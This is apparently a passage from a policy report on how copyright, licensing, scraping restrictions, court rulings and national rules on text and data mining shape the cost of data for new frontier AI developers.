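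Contracts are the more immediate obstacle, because developers of leading models often forbid customers to use the output to train competing models. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of a Tamil-language model trained from scratch, shows how a small team dealt with this restriction. The team used Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan the work, write code and invent users' questions, but used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to write the answers its own model would learn from.

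Even so, an audit found two places where text from leading models had got into the training data for answers. Two public datasets used late in pretraining had also come from such models. One of these, a Tamil translation of Stanford's Alpaca dataset, has a licence that permits commercial use, although Stanford released the original for non-commercial research. *Agaram 2.5B* argues that a model isn't a copy or adaptation of its training data, but concedes that this is not settled law. A small team can therefore breach someone's terms despite a serious effort to avoid it.

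These terms put a newcomer in much the same position as Ross, which needed material from a competitor. The newcomer's legal exposure is smaller because it would breach only a contract, but a developer can also cut off a customer it suspects of breaking the terms. The newcomer's best protection is that some firms release capable open-weight models under permissive licences, though those firms could stop releasing them.

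Synthetic text also has a technical weakness. If models learn mostly from other models' output, generation after generation, errors build up and unusual material disappears, an effect called model collapse. Developers can limit it by mixing in human writing and by checking answers, which is easiest in maths and code. AI-written pages are spreading through the web, and *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, in a Harvard law journal, asks whether the law should therefore guarantee access to human text. Firms that stored the web before 2022 have only a small advantage for now, because Common Crawl's older snapshots are free to download.

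### Images and video

Filtering by licence removes an even larger share of images than of text. In *AI needs better data than the law allows*, Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025) examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion images from the web, and found that fewer than 0.01% of them, under 600,000, had a clear licence for unrestricted use. Keeping only those images also skewed what the collection depicted. Letting creators opt out distorted it less than requiring permission in advance, which is consistent with the small losses Fan and colleagues found for text.

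A developer can find many more free images by looking for them directly than by relying on the filter. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents 12.4 million images, all in the public domain or under an equivalent waiver, which is more than twenty times what the filter would leave. It also lists a collection of 70 million images under various Creative Commons licences. Both collections are still far smaller than LAION-5B.

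Yet companies already sell image generators trained on licensed data, because stock libraries bring the work of many photographers under one contract. Adobe trains its Firefly models largely on Adobe Stock, a library it already runs, together with public-domain and openly licensed material. Bria and the video company Moonvalley also market their models as trained on licensed data. Shutterstock's deals suggest a price of $25 million to $50 million for access to one large library, which a well-funded start-up could pay. No comparable library offers text from the open web under one contract. Licensing works for images, but it favours companies that own a library, such as Adobe, because their rivals have to buy access.

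### Would the results hold at frontier scale?

Openly licensed text is clearly enough to train a useful small model, but there is too little of it for frontier models. Research cited by Kandpal and Raffel found little loss in performance from training on the same text four times. Four passes over the Comma collection's 460 billion tokens would provide about 1.8 trillion. Matching Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would take 33 passes, and Qwen3's 36 trillion would take 78. About half of the Common Pile text that can be dated was created since 2020, so the supply is growing. Even if it keeps doubling every five years, it would take roughly 15 years before four passes provided 15 trillion tokens.

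A real newcomer doesn't have to follow rules that strict. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, it could add scanned books. At the earlier estimate of $30 each, five million books would cost about $150 million and more than double the collection. It could also add synthetic text from open-weight models. Neither would fully replace the blogs and hobby pages, so the rules on scraping probably matter more at the frontier than the rules on books.

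Excluding unlicensed data could matter more or less for frontier models than it did in these experiments. Fan and colleagues note that larger models memorise more and do so faster, so they may learn more from a rare document than the small models in their study could. But the Norwegian team found that training on instructions narrowed the gap between its two models, and frontier developers do far more post-training. The ranking of data collections can also change with model size. In tests by Nezhurina and colleagues, MixtureVitae ranked eighth of nine collections with the smallest models and fourth with the largest. None of these tests covers the long software and research tasks that people now use frontier models for.

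Small differences in data quality can be expensive at this scale, because developers make up for worse data with more computing. Nezhurina and colleagues matched an existing model, SmolLM2, with about an eleventh of the computing by training on a better-filtered web collection, though their training method also differed. If avoiding risky text meant a frontier developer needed a fifth more computing to reach the same quality, the $2.1 billion training run estimated earlier for 2026 would cost an extra $420 million, more than twice the combined annual price of the Reddit, News Corp, Wiley and Shutterstock licences.

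Measuring that penalty would require training several large models that differ only in their data. One could use only openly licensed text, a second could add scanned books and synthetic text, a third could use the web minus sites that opt out, and a fourth could use everything. All four would need the same post-training and the same tests, including long practical tasks. Training smaller versions of each would show whether the gaps grow or shrink with size. The largest Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, already resembles the third, but measuring how the opt-outs affected its scores would require a matching model trained without that filtering.

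A large company could afford such an experiment. The Norwegian team needed 13,800 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 256 billion tokens. At that rate, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 million hours and cost $16 million, assuming $2 an hour. Four models would cost around $65 million, which is more than most universities can spend and about what Anthropic spent on computing every 14 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

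## Who can still collect data from the web and from platforms

Developers of frontier models spent little on most of their web text beyond the cost of copying it. Since about 2023, many site owners have tried to stop AI companies from collecting their content, and several platforms now sell their users' posts or keep them for their own models. Older developers copied much of the web before these restrictions existed, but newcomers have to collect their text under them. The restrictions could therefore matter more to a newcomer than the price of books.

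### How a site refuses a crawler

A crawler is a program that requests a web page, saves a copy and follows its links to find more pages. A site owner who wants to keep crawlers out has five main options, and many sites combine them.

1. The owner can name unwelcome crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, in the site's robots.txt file. Nothing happens to a crawler that ignores it.
2. The owner can forbid scraping in the site's terms of use. This doesn't stop a crawler either, but it may give the owner grounds to sue.
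3. The server can look for signs of automation, such as thousands of requests a minute from one address, and block them or demand that the visitor solve a CAPTCHA.
4. The owner can put pages behind a login. Every reader then has to open an account and accept the terms, and the site can cap how much each account reads.
5. The owner can charge. Under "pay per crawl", the server answers a crawler's request with a price and sends the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay.

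Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, introduced a pay-per-crawl programme in 2025. If each page held 1,000 tokens, a developer that wanted 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3, would need 15 billion pages. At a fee of a tenth of a cent per page, the developer would pay $15 million, and at ten cents it would pay $1.5 billion, whether or not it had any customers. A developer that fetches pages only to answer users' questions would pay roughly in proportion to its use, which a start-up could afford much more easily.

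### Which refusals US courts enforce

US copyright law restricts unlicensed copying, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure. It alleged that OpenAI had encouraged sites to use robots.txt, found that obeying the files hindered OpenAI's own work, and reprogrammed its crawler, GPTBot, to ignore them.

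Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the cases against OpenAI in Manhattan, rejected the claim on 15 December 2025. Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, calls this the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. Stein compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign (quoted in Goldman, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding*). Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis add more detail to its complaint. He reasoned that a crawler obeys the file only if its maker programs it to, so the file is a request even if every reputable company honours it.

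The ruling helps newcomers a little, since a binding robots.txt would have closed those pages to every firm that hadn't already copied them. But Goldman points out that the ruling covers only section 1201. Courts haven't settled whether a crawler that ignores robots.txt trespasses on the site's servers or breaks computer-fraud law.

Judges disagree about whether platforms can use their terms of use to stop scraping. X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites and sells the results. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Alsup (2024) dismissed the claims about copying and selling posts. He held that because X has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, federal copyright law overrides any contract that would let X control the copying of them. In his view, X was happy to allow the copying "so long as it gets paid". He also quoted an appeals court's worry that giving platforms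 this much control could create "information monopolies".

Alsup did allow X's claims about how Bright Data accessed its site. X alleged that scrapers open fake accounts and rotate through millions of internet addresses to get around its limits. It also alleged that scrapers make up only 3% to 5% of traffic but 99% of requests to some parts of the site, and that the extra servers cost it more than $100 million a year. A start-up that crawls slowly and without fake accounts would have a better defence, though it would take far longer to collect a frontier-sized dataset.

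The case probably won't produce a final answer. In April 2025, Alsup let Bright Data pursue most of its antitrust claims against X, including an allegation that X restricted its data to help Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). Two months later, the companies told the court they had a settlement in principle, according to MLex's *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025).

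Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) warned that Alsup's reasoning, first set out in a May 2024 ruling, could make it harder for companies to block scrapers through contracts. Reddit also has only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, so the same reasoning should have weakened the suit it filed against Anthropic in June 2025. But in March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson, of the same federal court as Alsup, held that copyright law didn't override Reddit's claims. She treated Reddit's ban on commercial scraping as a contractual right distinct from copyright, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

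Thompson sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Anthropic had done what Reddit alleges. If Reddit wins there, a platform could charge for text it doesn't own, even where copyright law would let a developer train on it for free. That might be worse for newcomers than a ruling that training isn't fair use, because any website can post terms of use.

Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity concerns SearchGuard, a Google system that uses CAPTCHAs and other tests to block automated programs from its search results. Reddit says SerpApi sells a tool that gets past SearchGuard by imitating human users, and that Perplexity used the tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's results for Perplexity's own answers. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) alleges that SerpApi and two other firms reached almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July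 2025.

Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of these claims go ahead in July 2026, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out his reasoning. SearchGuard counts as a lock even though any human can read the same pages, just as a door with face recognition is locked to strangers but opens for residents. Reddit doesn't have to own the posts, because the statute lets any injured person sue. Engelmayer also found it plausible that Reddit lost money because SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence.

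This matters a lot to a firm without a licence, because the statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every page as one act, a start-up that got past the blocks on a million pages would ordinarily owe at least $200 million. Fair use might not protect it, because appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention has to be connected to copyright infringement, and Engelmayer didn't choose a side. Where the law requires no connection, a developer could be liable for getting past the blocks even if training on the pages was fair use.

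The same month, a judge in California dismissed Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same system. Google had 21 days to try again, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lawsuit Against SerpApi Over Scraping Search Results Dismissed* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* explains that Google could try again only over copyrighted items in the fact boxes on its results pages, such as licensed images, and not over ordinary lists of links. Engelmayer thought Reddit had a better case than Google because Reddit had described the terms of its licence to Google in detail.

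Computer-fraud law has recently given site owners less help. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled an order against Perplexity's AI assistant, which visits Amazon on behalf of people with accounts there (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the court decided only that, on these facts, Perplexity itself hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. A developer that runs its own crawler could hardly argue that it hadn't accessed the sites it crawls.

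### How much of the web has closed

In 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers, checked the sites behind C4, a collection of web text that many developers had trained on. It found that in about a year, site owners had completely closed roughly 5% of the text in C4 to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28%. Terms of use restricted crawling for 45% of all the text in C4.

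In their 2025 experiment, Fan and colleagues removed 8% of tokens from a different collection and used a different test for what counts as closed, so the two figures don't show a trend. The share of all text is also a poor guide to what a newcomer loses, because the sites that close tend to be the ones with something to sell, such as news publishers.

Cloudflare could close far more of the web at once. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) reports that the company routes about 20% of global web traffic and recently began blocking AI crawlers by default. Its share of traffic doesn't measure its share of the web's text, and site owners can change the setting, but most people leave defaults alone. Cloudflare also sells protection against crawlers and handles the payments when sites charge them, so it gains commercially if more owners want to block or charge crawlers.

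### What the early crawlers kept

Radsch argues that large developers amassed unlicensed data while the law was unclear and can now present themselves as responsible buyers of licences that smaller rivals can't afford. If so, restricting access to web data protects the developers that have already copied it.

Common Crawl's free archive weakens this argument for older pages, because it still holds text from sites that have since blocked AI crawlers. The archive has more than 250 billion pages, so a developer could match Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens by keeping an average of 60 tokens a page. Many of those pages are repeat copies, so the developer would need to keep more than that from each distinct page. But FineWeb, the filtered collection that did well in the training experiments, came entirely from Common Crawl.

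Common Crawl's archive has gaps because its crawler samples sites instead of copying them whole, obeys robots.txt, and doesn't collect pages behind a login. A large developer with its own crawlers may have much fuller copies of forums and newspapers that later restricted access. Developers don't publish these archives, so outsiders can't measure the difference.

A newcomer's access to old pages also depends on the law staying as it is. If a court or legislature required every developer to apply websites' current refusals to pages collected earlier, as the Apertus project does by choice, new developers would lose access to that text, while established ones might keep models already trained on it.

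Having crawled a site early doesn't help a firm get its new pages. If a site blocks every AI crawler, neither OpenAI nor a start-up can crawl what it publishes from then on. Only firms that have a licence, or whose crawlers the site depends on too much to block, can still get the new text lawfully.

### Google's crawler

Googlebot, Google's crawler, is the main example of a crawler that sites can't easily refuse. It collects pages for the search index, and Google also uses those pages in its AI products. According to Radsch, Google has more than 85% of general search in many countries, so a site that blocks Googlebot loses most of the readers who find it by searching. Sites can use a separate control, Google-Extended, to keep their pages out of Google's AI products outside search. That control didn't cover the AI summaries in search, which by the end of 2025 appeared on more than 60% of searches.

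*Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an estimate that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, Google's image crawler 3.3%, and the rest of Google's crawlers 4.3%. These figures measure how much each crawler was used, not how many pages would have refused it. A proper comparison would send several companies' crawlers to the same pages and count the refusals. In one clear case of unequal access, Radsch reports, Reddit blocked every search engine's crawler except Google's after making a deal with Google.

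In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their pages from its AI, including the AI features in search, without being penalized in ordinary search results. The order covers both training on pages and using them to answer a particular question, and it applies to what Google shows people in the UK. Some publishers doubted that they could use the new controls, because the AI summaries are so prominent that opting out of them might lose too many readers.

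The order reduces Google's advantage in new pages more than its advantage in old ones. Google doesn't have to remove anything already in its models. The CMA also lets it use withheld pages that turn up in open datasets, because anyone can use those datasets. The CMA expected the order to do little damage to the quality of Google's AI, partly because Google already has a large index. That reasoning fairly directly supports the idea that an early start gives some advantage, at least in Google's case.

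A start-up doesn't gain access to the pages that Google loses. It benefits only because Google's lead shrinks, and perhaps because publishers with more bargaining power become keener to sell to several buyers. Google complained that it could face heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals, but from a newcomer's point of view that is the purpose of the restrictions.

Some publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI, so that a site could block one and allow the other. The regulator thought this would cost too much, because a second crawler would have to visit the whole web again, and small costs for each site would add up. *Reforms to Google's web search dominance could address a "fundamental asymmetry"*, from the University of Exeter, reports that a group of academics thinks the opt-out may not be workable and that separation may be necessary.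 *Google's AI advantage*, by Palmieri and Hufnagel on Cloudflare's blog, also argues for separation. Cloudflare would benefit, since its customers could then block Google's AI crawler without disappearing from search.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened its own investigation into whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and video creators, and whether it gives itself "privileged access" to their content at the expense of rival AI developers, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025). Of all the issues in these cases, the second is the closest to whether access to data keeps competitors out, but opening an investigation does not establish that it does.

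### Data that platforms collect from their own users

The Commission's inquiry also covers YouTube, where Google can collect videos without a crawler. Anyone who uploads a video must let Google use it for AI training and other purposes without payment, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use*. Radsch reports that Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks its terms of service.

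People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. If a third of that is speech at 150 words a minute, which is a guess, the transcripts would come to roughly a trillion tokens a year. Matching Llama 3's training data would take about fifteen years of uploads, and much of the speech would be repetitive or poor. The pictures and sound may be worth more than the transcripts to a developer that wants its model to understand video.

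Other platforms have similar stores of data. Meta has trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts, X has given its users' posts to xAI, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn and the code-sharing site GitHub. No copyright ruling is likely to remove this advantage. If courts decide that training needs permission, these companies can say their users already gave it, and even if all training is fair use, a rival still has to get past the login page and the terms. Privacy law has had some effect, since Meta gave Europeans a way to opt out of training after a backlash and lawsuits. Competition law might do more if a regulator forced a platform to share its data.

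Radsch calls the way these stores combine with other data "layered data power." A large firm has data from its own users, licensed data, scraped pages, and synthetic text from its models. Each can make the others more useful, so the feedback loop that Peukert describes can run across several of the firm's products. A rival with the same scraped pages might still fall behind. Large firms can also promise to cover their customers' copyright liabilities, as Microsoft and Google do, but a start-up can't credibly make that promise.

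This is a plausible account of how an advantage could grow, but Radsch's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how much any layer improves a model. The paper also includes some contrary evidence. Exclusive deals between content owners and AI developers are extremely rare, and Radsch concludes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as they stay rare.

The effect of data access is hard to separate from the effect of computing power, because the firms with the best data also tend to have the most chips. Google has YouTube, a crawler that few sites block, and an enormous supply of chips. If it pulls ahead, we won't be able to tell which of these was responsible just by looking at who can crawl which pages. Equal access to data wouldn't necessarily make the industry less concentrated, either. The computer scientist Vincent points out that open data can favor private companies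 over non-profits and public projects, because companies with more computing power can do more with the same files.

Firms that have either a platform or the money for computing power, but not both, are better evidence of which matters more. Reddit has one of the world's largest collections of human conversation and sells access to it instead of building a frontier model. Anthropic has no social network or search engine, yet it built some of the most capable models with a great deal of money for chips. These cases suggest that a platform matters less than computing power. However, Anthropic was already collecting data in 2021, before most of these restrictions existed, so its success is weak evidence about a firm that starts now.

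## How rules and payment schemes differ between countries

A new developer can start outside the United States. Since 2019 Japan has let companies copy almost any published work for machine analysis, while Britain requires commercial developers to get permission for the same copying. So far, the countries with the loosest rules don't have more frontier developers. This is only limited evidence that the cost of data doesn't decide who can build frontier models, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

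### What each country allows

A text and data mining exception lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Countries differ mainly on whether companies may do this for profit and whether copyright owners can refuse. The table includes the United States for comparison.

| Place | Rule for commercial training | Scraped pages | Purchased and scanned books | Pirated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
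| United States | Fair use, case by case | Unsettled | Fair use, according to one trial court | Judges disagree |
| European Union | Exception for works the developer can lawfully access, unless the owner opts out | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Allowed unless the owner opts out | Outside the exception |
| Japan | Broad exception for data analysis, with no opt-out | Allowed unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Allowed on the same condition | Not expressly excluded, but official guidance warns against knowingly using pirate sites |
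| Singapore | Exception for computational data analysis, with no opt-out | Allowed with lawful access | Allowed | Excluded if the developer knew, or for blatant pirate sites should have known |
| United Kingdom | Exception for non-commercial research only | Licence needed | Licence needed | Infringing |
| China | No specific exception; public AI services must use lawful sources | Unsettled | Unsettled | Breaks the lawful-source rule |
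| India | No specific exception | Unsettled | Unsettled | Infringing |

The Japanese rule is Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, and Singapore's is section 244 of its 2021 Act. Singapore also prevents copyright owners from using contracts, including a website's terms of use, to forbid what the exception allows. A similar rule in the United States would have resolved much of the dispute over Reddit's terms.

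Piracy is risky almost everywhere, so countries differ most over books that a developer has bought. A firm that buys a million books and scans them to train a commercial model is fairly safe in Japan and Singapore. In Britain it needs permission, because buying a book doesn't include the right to scan it for commercial training. In the EU it can scan the books unless the publisher has objected, but it may keep the copies only for as long as text and data mining requires, so a permanent library like Anthropic's might need another legal basis.

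The EU's opt-out is hard for both copyright owners and AI developers to use. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that owners have no standard way to express a refusal and that developers struggle to detect the many signals in use. Courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary have disagreed about what counts as a valid opt-out. Creative Commons, the advocacy group behind open licences, makes similar complaints in *Key Issues* (2026) and proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. A registry would help small developers most, since checking one list costs far less than interpreting millions of websites. Losing the opted-out pages matters less than the cost of checking for opt-outs, at least for general-purpose models, since Fan and colleagues found that honouring robots.txt did little harm to a small one.

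The EU's AI Act also requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs. They must publish a summary of the data they trained on.

The British government had favoured a version of the EU rule that would let commercial developers train on any work whose owner hadn't opted out, but it dropped that preference after protests from artists. In its March 2026 report, it leaned towards licensing but gave no timetable, according to an essay on longform.social. The existing law stays in force in the meantime.

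### Training in one country and selling in another

Copyright law is territorial, so a British court ordinarily applies British law only to copying that happened in Britain. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, but had to drop its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

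Getty then argued that the finished model was an infringing copy, which Stability had brought into the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this because the model's weights don't store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about its watermark appearing in some images. It has appealed the ruling on whether the model is an infringing copy.

A week after the British ruling, a Munich court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a language model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that holding them in the weights counted as copying, and that the mining exception didn't cover it. This was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal.

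The disagreement over whether a model contains copies matters more for market entry than either result. If a model contains copies, a German court can act against it wherever the developer trained it. If it doesn't, Britain's strict rule binds mainly developers that train in Britain, and they would probably respond by renting chips abroad. A start-up can do that about as easily as a large firm, so a strict national rule may drive some data-centre business abroad without keeping anyone out of the market.

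The EU's highest court will soon give its own ruling in a dispute between the publisher Like Company and Google. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026) describes it as the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the court. Like Company complains that Google's chatbot Gemini used its news articles to answer questions. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026).

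Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, since nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on these articles, but he discussed them anyway. In his view, the international limits on copyright exceptions are no reason to read the mining exception more narrowly, because training doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice its owner.

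He was less favorable to AI developers on retrieval, which he treated as an online use of a press publication that EU law lets publishers control. The court doesn't have to follow him. If it follows him, a newcomer could train in Europe on pages whose owners haven't objected, but might still have to pay publishers every year for news.

### Do permissive countries have more frontier developers?

Clear legal permission to train on copyrighted work is evidently not enough to create a frontier developer, and some firms have succeeded without it. Japan and Singapore have had some of the world's clearest permissions for several years, but neither has produced a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all developed under American fair use, which was uncertain then and still is. Mistral started in France under the EU's opt-out rules.

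There is some evidence that allowing data mining helps more ordinary innovation. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, reports that research output, patents and the founding of new ventures grow about 0.5% faster in countries whose copyright law allows data mining or something similar. The underlying studies control for population, prosperity, research spending and the rule of law. Peukert calls the result a correlation and warns that other causes are hard to rule out. For example, governments keen on technology may pass mining exceptions alongside other measures that help the industry.

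Lack of money probably explains most of why Japan's rule hasn't produced a company like OpenAI. By the earlier estimates, a newcomer at the frontier needs around $5 billion a year, and the most expensive data package would take 29% of that. Even if data were free, the newcomer would still need more than $3.5 billion a year. It would also need chips, which are scarce, and researchers, many of whom already work for American companies.

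No country has yet enforced a strict rule against frontier developers that could not train elsewhere, so the comparison also cannot show what effect such a rule would have. Britain's law is strict as written, but *Getty* suggests that developers can easily avoid it by training abroad. If every large market required payment regardless of where training took place, the results could be quite different from any in the table.

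### Chinese developers and where their data comes from

China is the most informative case, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax have built very capable models while American export controls limited their access to the best chips. Arthur Mensch says in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that major companies in the US and China, which compete with his company Mistral, train under "permissive or non-existent copyright rules".

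China's 2023 rules require public AI services to use data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property. They don't specify whether training on a copyrighted page is lawful, and the best-known Chinese rulings on AI and copyright concern what the systems produce.

Chinese developers disclose about as little as American ones. DeepSeek gives the size of the dataset for its main language models but not its sources. Its 2024 paper on DeepSeek-VL, a model that reads images, discloses more, listing about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a shadow library. The archive's operators wrote in 2025 that they had given about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, fast bulk access. They have an interest in exaggerating their importance, but the DeepSeek-VL paper supports at least part of their claim.

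Alibaba's report on Qwen3 describes two other sources: text extracted from PDF-style documents and text written by earlier Qwen models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models.

These sources could be worth a lot to a developer with low training costs. At the rate Anthropic settled for, a million pirated books would cost about $214 million. DeepSeek put the computing cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding staff, failed experiments and the purchase of chips. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, the books would have cost several times as much. Data costs that look minor beside Anthropic's budget might have stopped a firm like DeepSeek.

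China's experience gives some support to the idea that loose enforcement makes entry easier, but the size of the effect is unclear because Chinese developers also have a huge home market, many good engineers and a government that wants them to succeed. They could also learn from models and published research that others had paid for.

Foreign courts can reach some Chinese AI developers. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in Los Angeles over its video generator, Hailuo, which they say copies their characters. American copyright law doesn't ordinarily cover copying that takes place entirely abroad, so the studios have a stronger claim about videos MiniMax delivers to American customers than about training in China. Such a suit is a much greater threat to a firm that sells in the United States or has assets there than to one that puts its weights online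 for Americans to run themselves.

### What the EU may change

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the Commission to clarify the rules and perhaps update them. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the Parliament wants voluntary collective licences for each sector, full transparency from AI providers, and opt-outs managed by the EU's intellectual property office. If a provider isn't transparent, courts would presume infringement until the provider proved otherwise. The resolution has no legal force, since only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

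The committee text, *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2026), calls for an itemised list of every protected work used in training. It would apply EU copyright rules to any provider selling in the EU, wherever it trained its model. A provider that lost a case on the presumption would also pay the copyright owner's reasonable legal costs.

Firms that train in Europe are now at a disadvantage to those that train abroad. Applying the rules wherever training took place would remove this reason to train elsewhere. The itemised list is more worrying for newcomers. A developer can easily list the addresses of the pages it used, but it is much harder to work out which of several billion pages are under copyright and who owns them. A firm that got this wrong would face the presumption in court and pay about as much for lawyers as Google would.

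So far, the Commission has mostly gathered input. LexisNexis' *EU copyright and AI* (2026) reports that two weeks after the vote, the head of the Commission's copyright unit said it was "premature" to say whether new legislation was necessary. In May the Commission opened a call for evidence (Agence Europe, *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules*). Its stated aims were to pay creators better and make it easier for AI developers to get content. A narrower consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November. Based on MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026), any legislative proposal would come in early 2027 at the earliest, and negotiating it would take longer.

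### Four ways to make developers pay

The simplest payment scheme is a voluntary collective licence, which needs no new law. Many owners authorise one body to sell permission for all of them, as songwriters do for radio. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency has announced a licence that covers AI training, and the Swedish music society STIM launched one in September 2025. Web publishers have a similar project called Real Simple Licensing, which Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* describes as a single point of contact for terms and royalties.

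Several existing "AI licences" wouldn't help anyone build a frontier model. The US Copyright Clearance Center's licence covers companies that use articles internally, for example to summarise them. The Australian licence lets staff paste news into a chatbot and share the answers with colleagues.

A true training licence could help a start-up by letting it sign one contract instead of thousands. But the licence covers only the owners who join, so the start-up would still face legal risk from using everyone else's work. The effect on entry also depends on the price. A flat fee would be a far greater burden for a small firm than for a large one, as in the earlier example of two developers that each owe $300 million.

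Under a statutory licence, the law gives every developer permission and a regulator sets the fee. Peukert favours this for Europe, with a royalty charged as a percentage of AI sales. An Indian government committee proposed a similar scheme in December 2025. Under its proposal, developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, owners couldn't refuse, and a central body would collect a share of revenue once a developer began to earn money. This timing helps newcomers, because they would owe nothing while building their first model.

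Mistral has proposed a levy on anyone selling AI models in Europe. Sellers would pay a percentage of revenue into a fund for European culture and in return would be protected from lawsuits over training on public web pages. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives the rate as 1% to 1.5%, and objects that creators could no longer refuse the use of their work or negotiate a price for it.

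*Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, proposes a more detailed version, developed after consulting Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Companies would pay a share of their EU revenue into a fund, regardless of where they trained their models, and owners of public web pages could no longer opt out of training. The fund would pay creators through collecting societies and set aside a fixed part for libraries, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects.

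Small firms could easily afford either levy. At 1.5%, a developer with $1 billion of European revenue would owe $15 million. Its European revenue would have to reach almost $12 billion before the levy cost as much as the $179 million basket of licences described earlier. But the levy wouldn't replace all of those licences, because Open Future's scheme excludes paywalled content and retrieval. A developer that wanted today's *Wall Street Journal* would also have to pay News Corp.

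Mistral would benefit from the idea because it would pay little, its American rivals would pay a lot, and everyone's legal risk would fall. Those are also fairly good reasons for anyone else who wants more competition to support it.

In the same *ProMarket* symposium as Peukert, the law professor Kristelia García proposes a "compulsory access license" aimed at exclusive deals. An owner could sell exclusive rights to one developer for about six months, after which any other developer could use the material at a rate set by a public body. The rate would deliberately be slightly worse than a fair private bargain, so that owners would prefer to negotiate. The licence would not apply to owners who signed no exclusive deals.

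The proposal is neat but would seldom apply, because exclusive deals are rare. It wouldn't have helped Ross Intelligence either, because Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence but gave no one else an exclusive one. News also loses most of its value within six months. The proposal would work best as a deterrent, by making it pointless to pay extra for exclusive rights to an old archive.

### The European Parliament's economic model

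Peukert's study compares four policies in a mathematical model. Developers train on a stock of existing works, which slowly goes out of date unless creators keep adding new ones. The value of AI to its users is

*A = σ^γ × D × μ^m*

Here *D* is the stock of works and *σ* is the share of it that developers may use. *μ* is the flow of new works divided by the flow needed to keep the stock fresh, capped at 1. The exponents *γ* and *m* set the harm from missing and outdated works. A royalty pays creators to keep working, but it raises the price of AI.

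Peukert takes the numbers from several sources. American users would need about $97 billion a year to give up AI, according to a survey that offered them real money. The figure for the drop in new works comes from the photo site Unsplash, where contributors uploaded about 21% less after the site released their pictures for commercial AI research. Peukert assumes that running the payment system costs 10% of the royalties, the average for 19 European collecting societies.

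The results below are in billions of dollars a year. The last column isn't in the study but is calculated from the administrative costs, which are a tenth of the royalties, and from what AI firms have left.

| Policy | Total benefit to society | Royalty as a share of AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence at the best rate | 98.8 | 51% |
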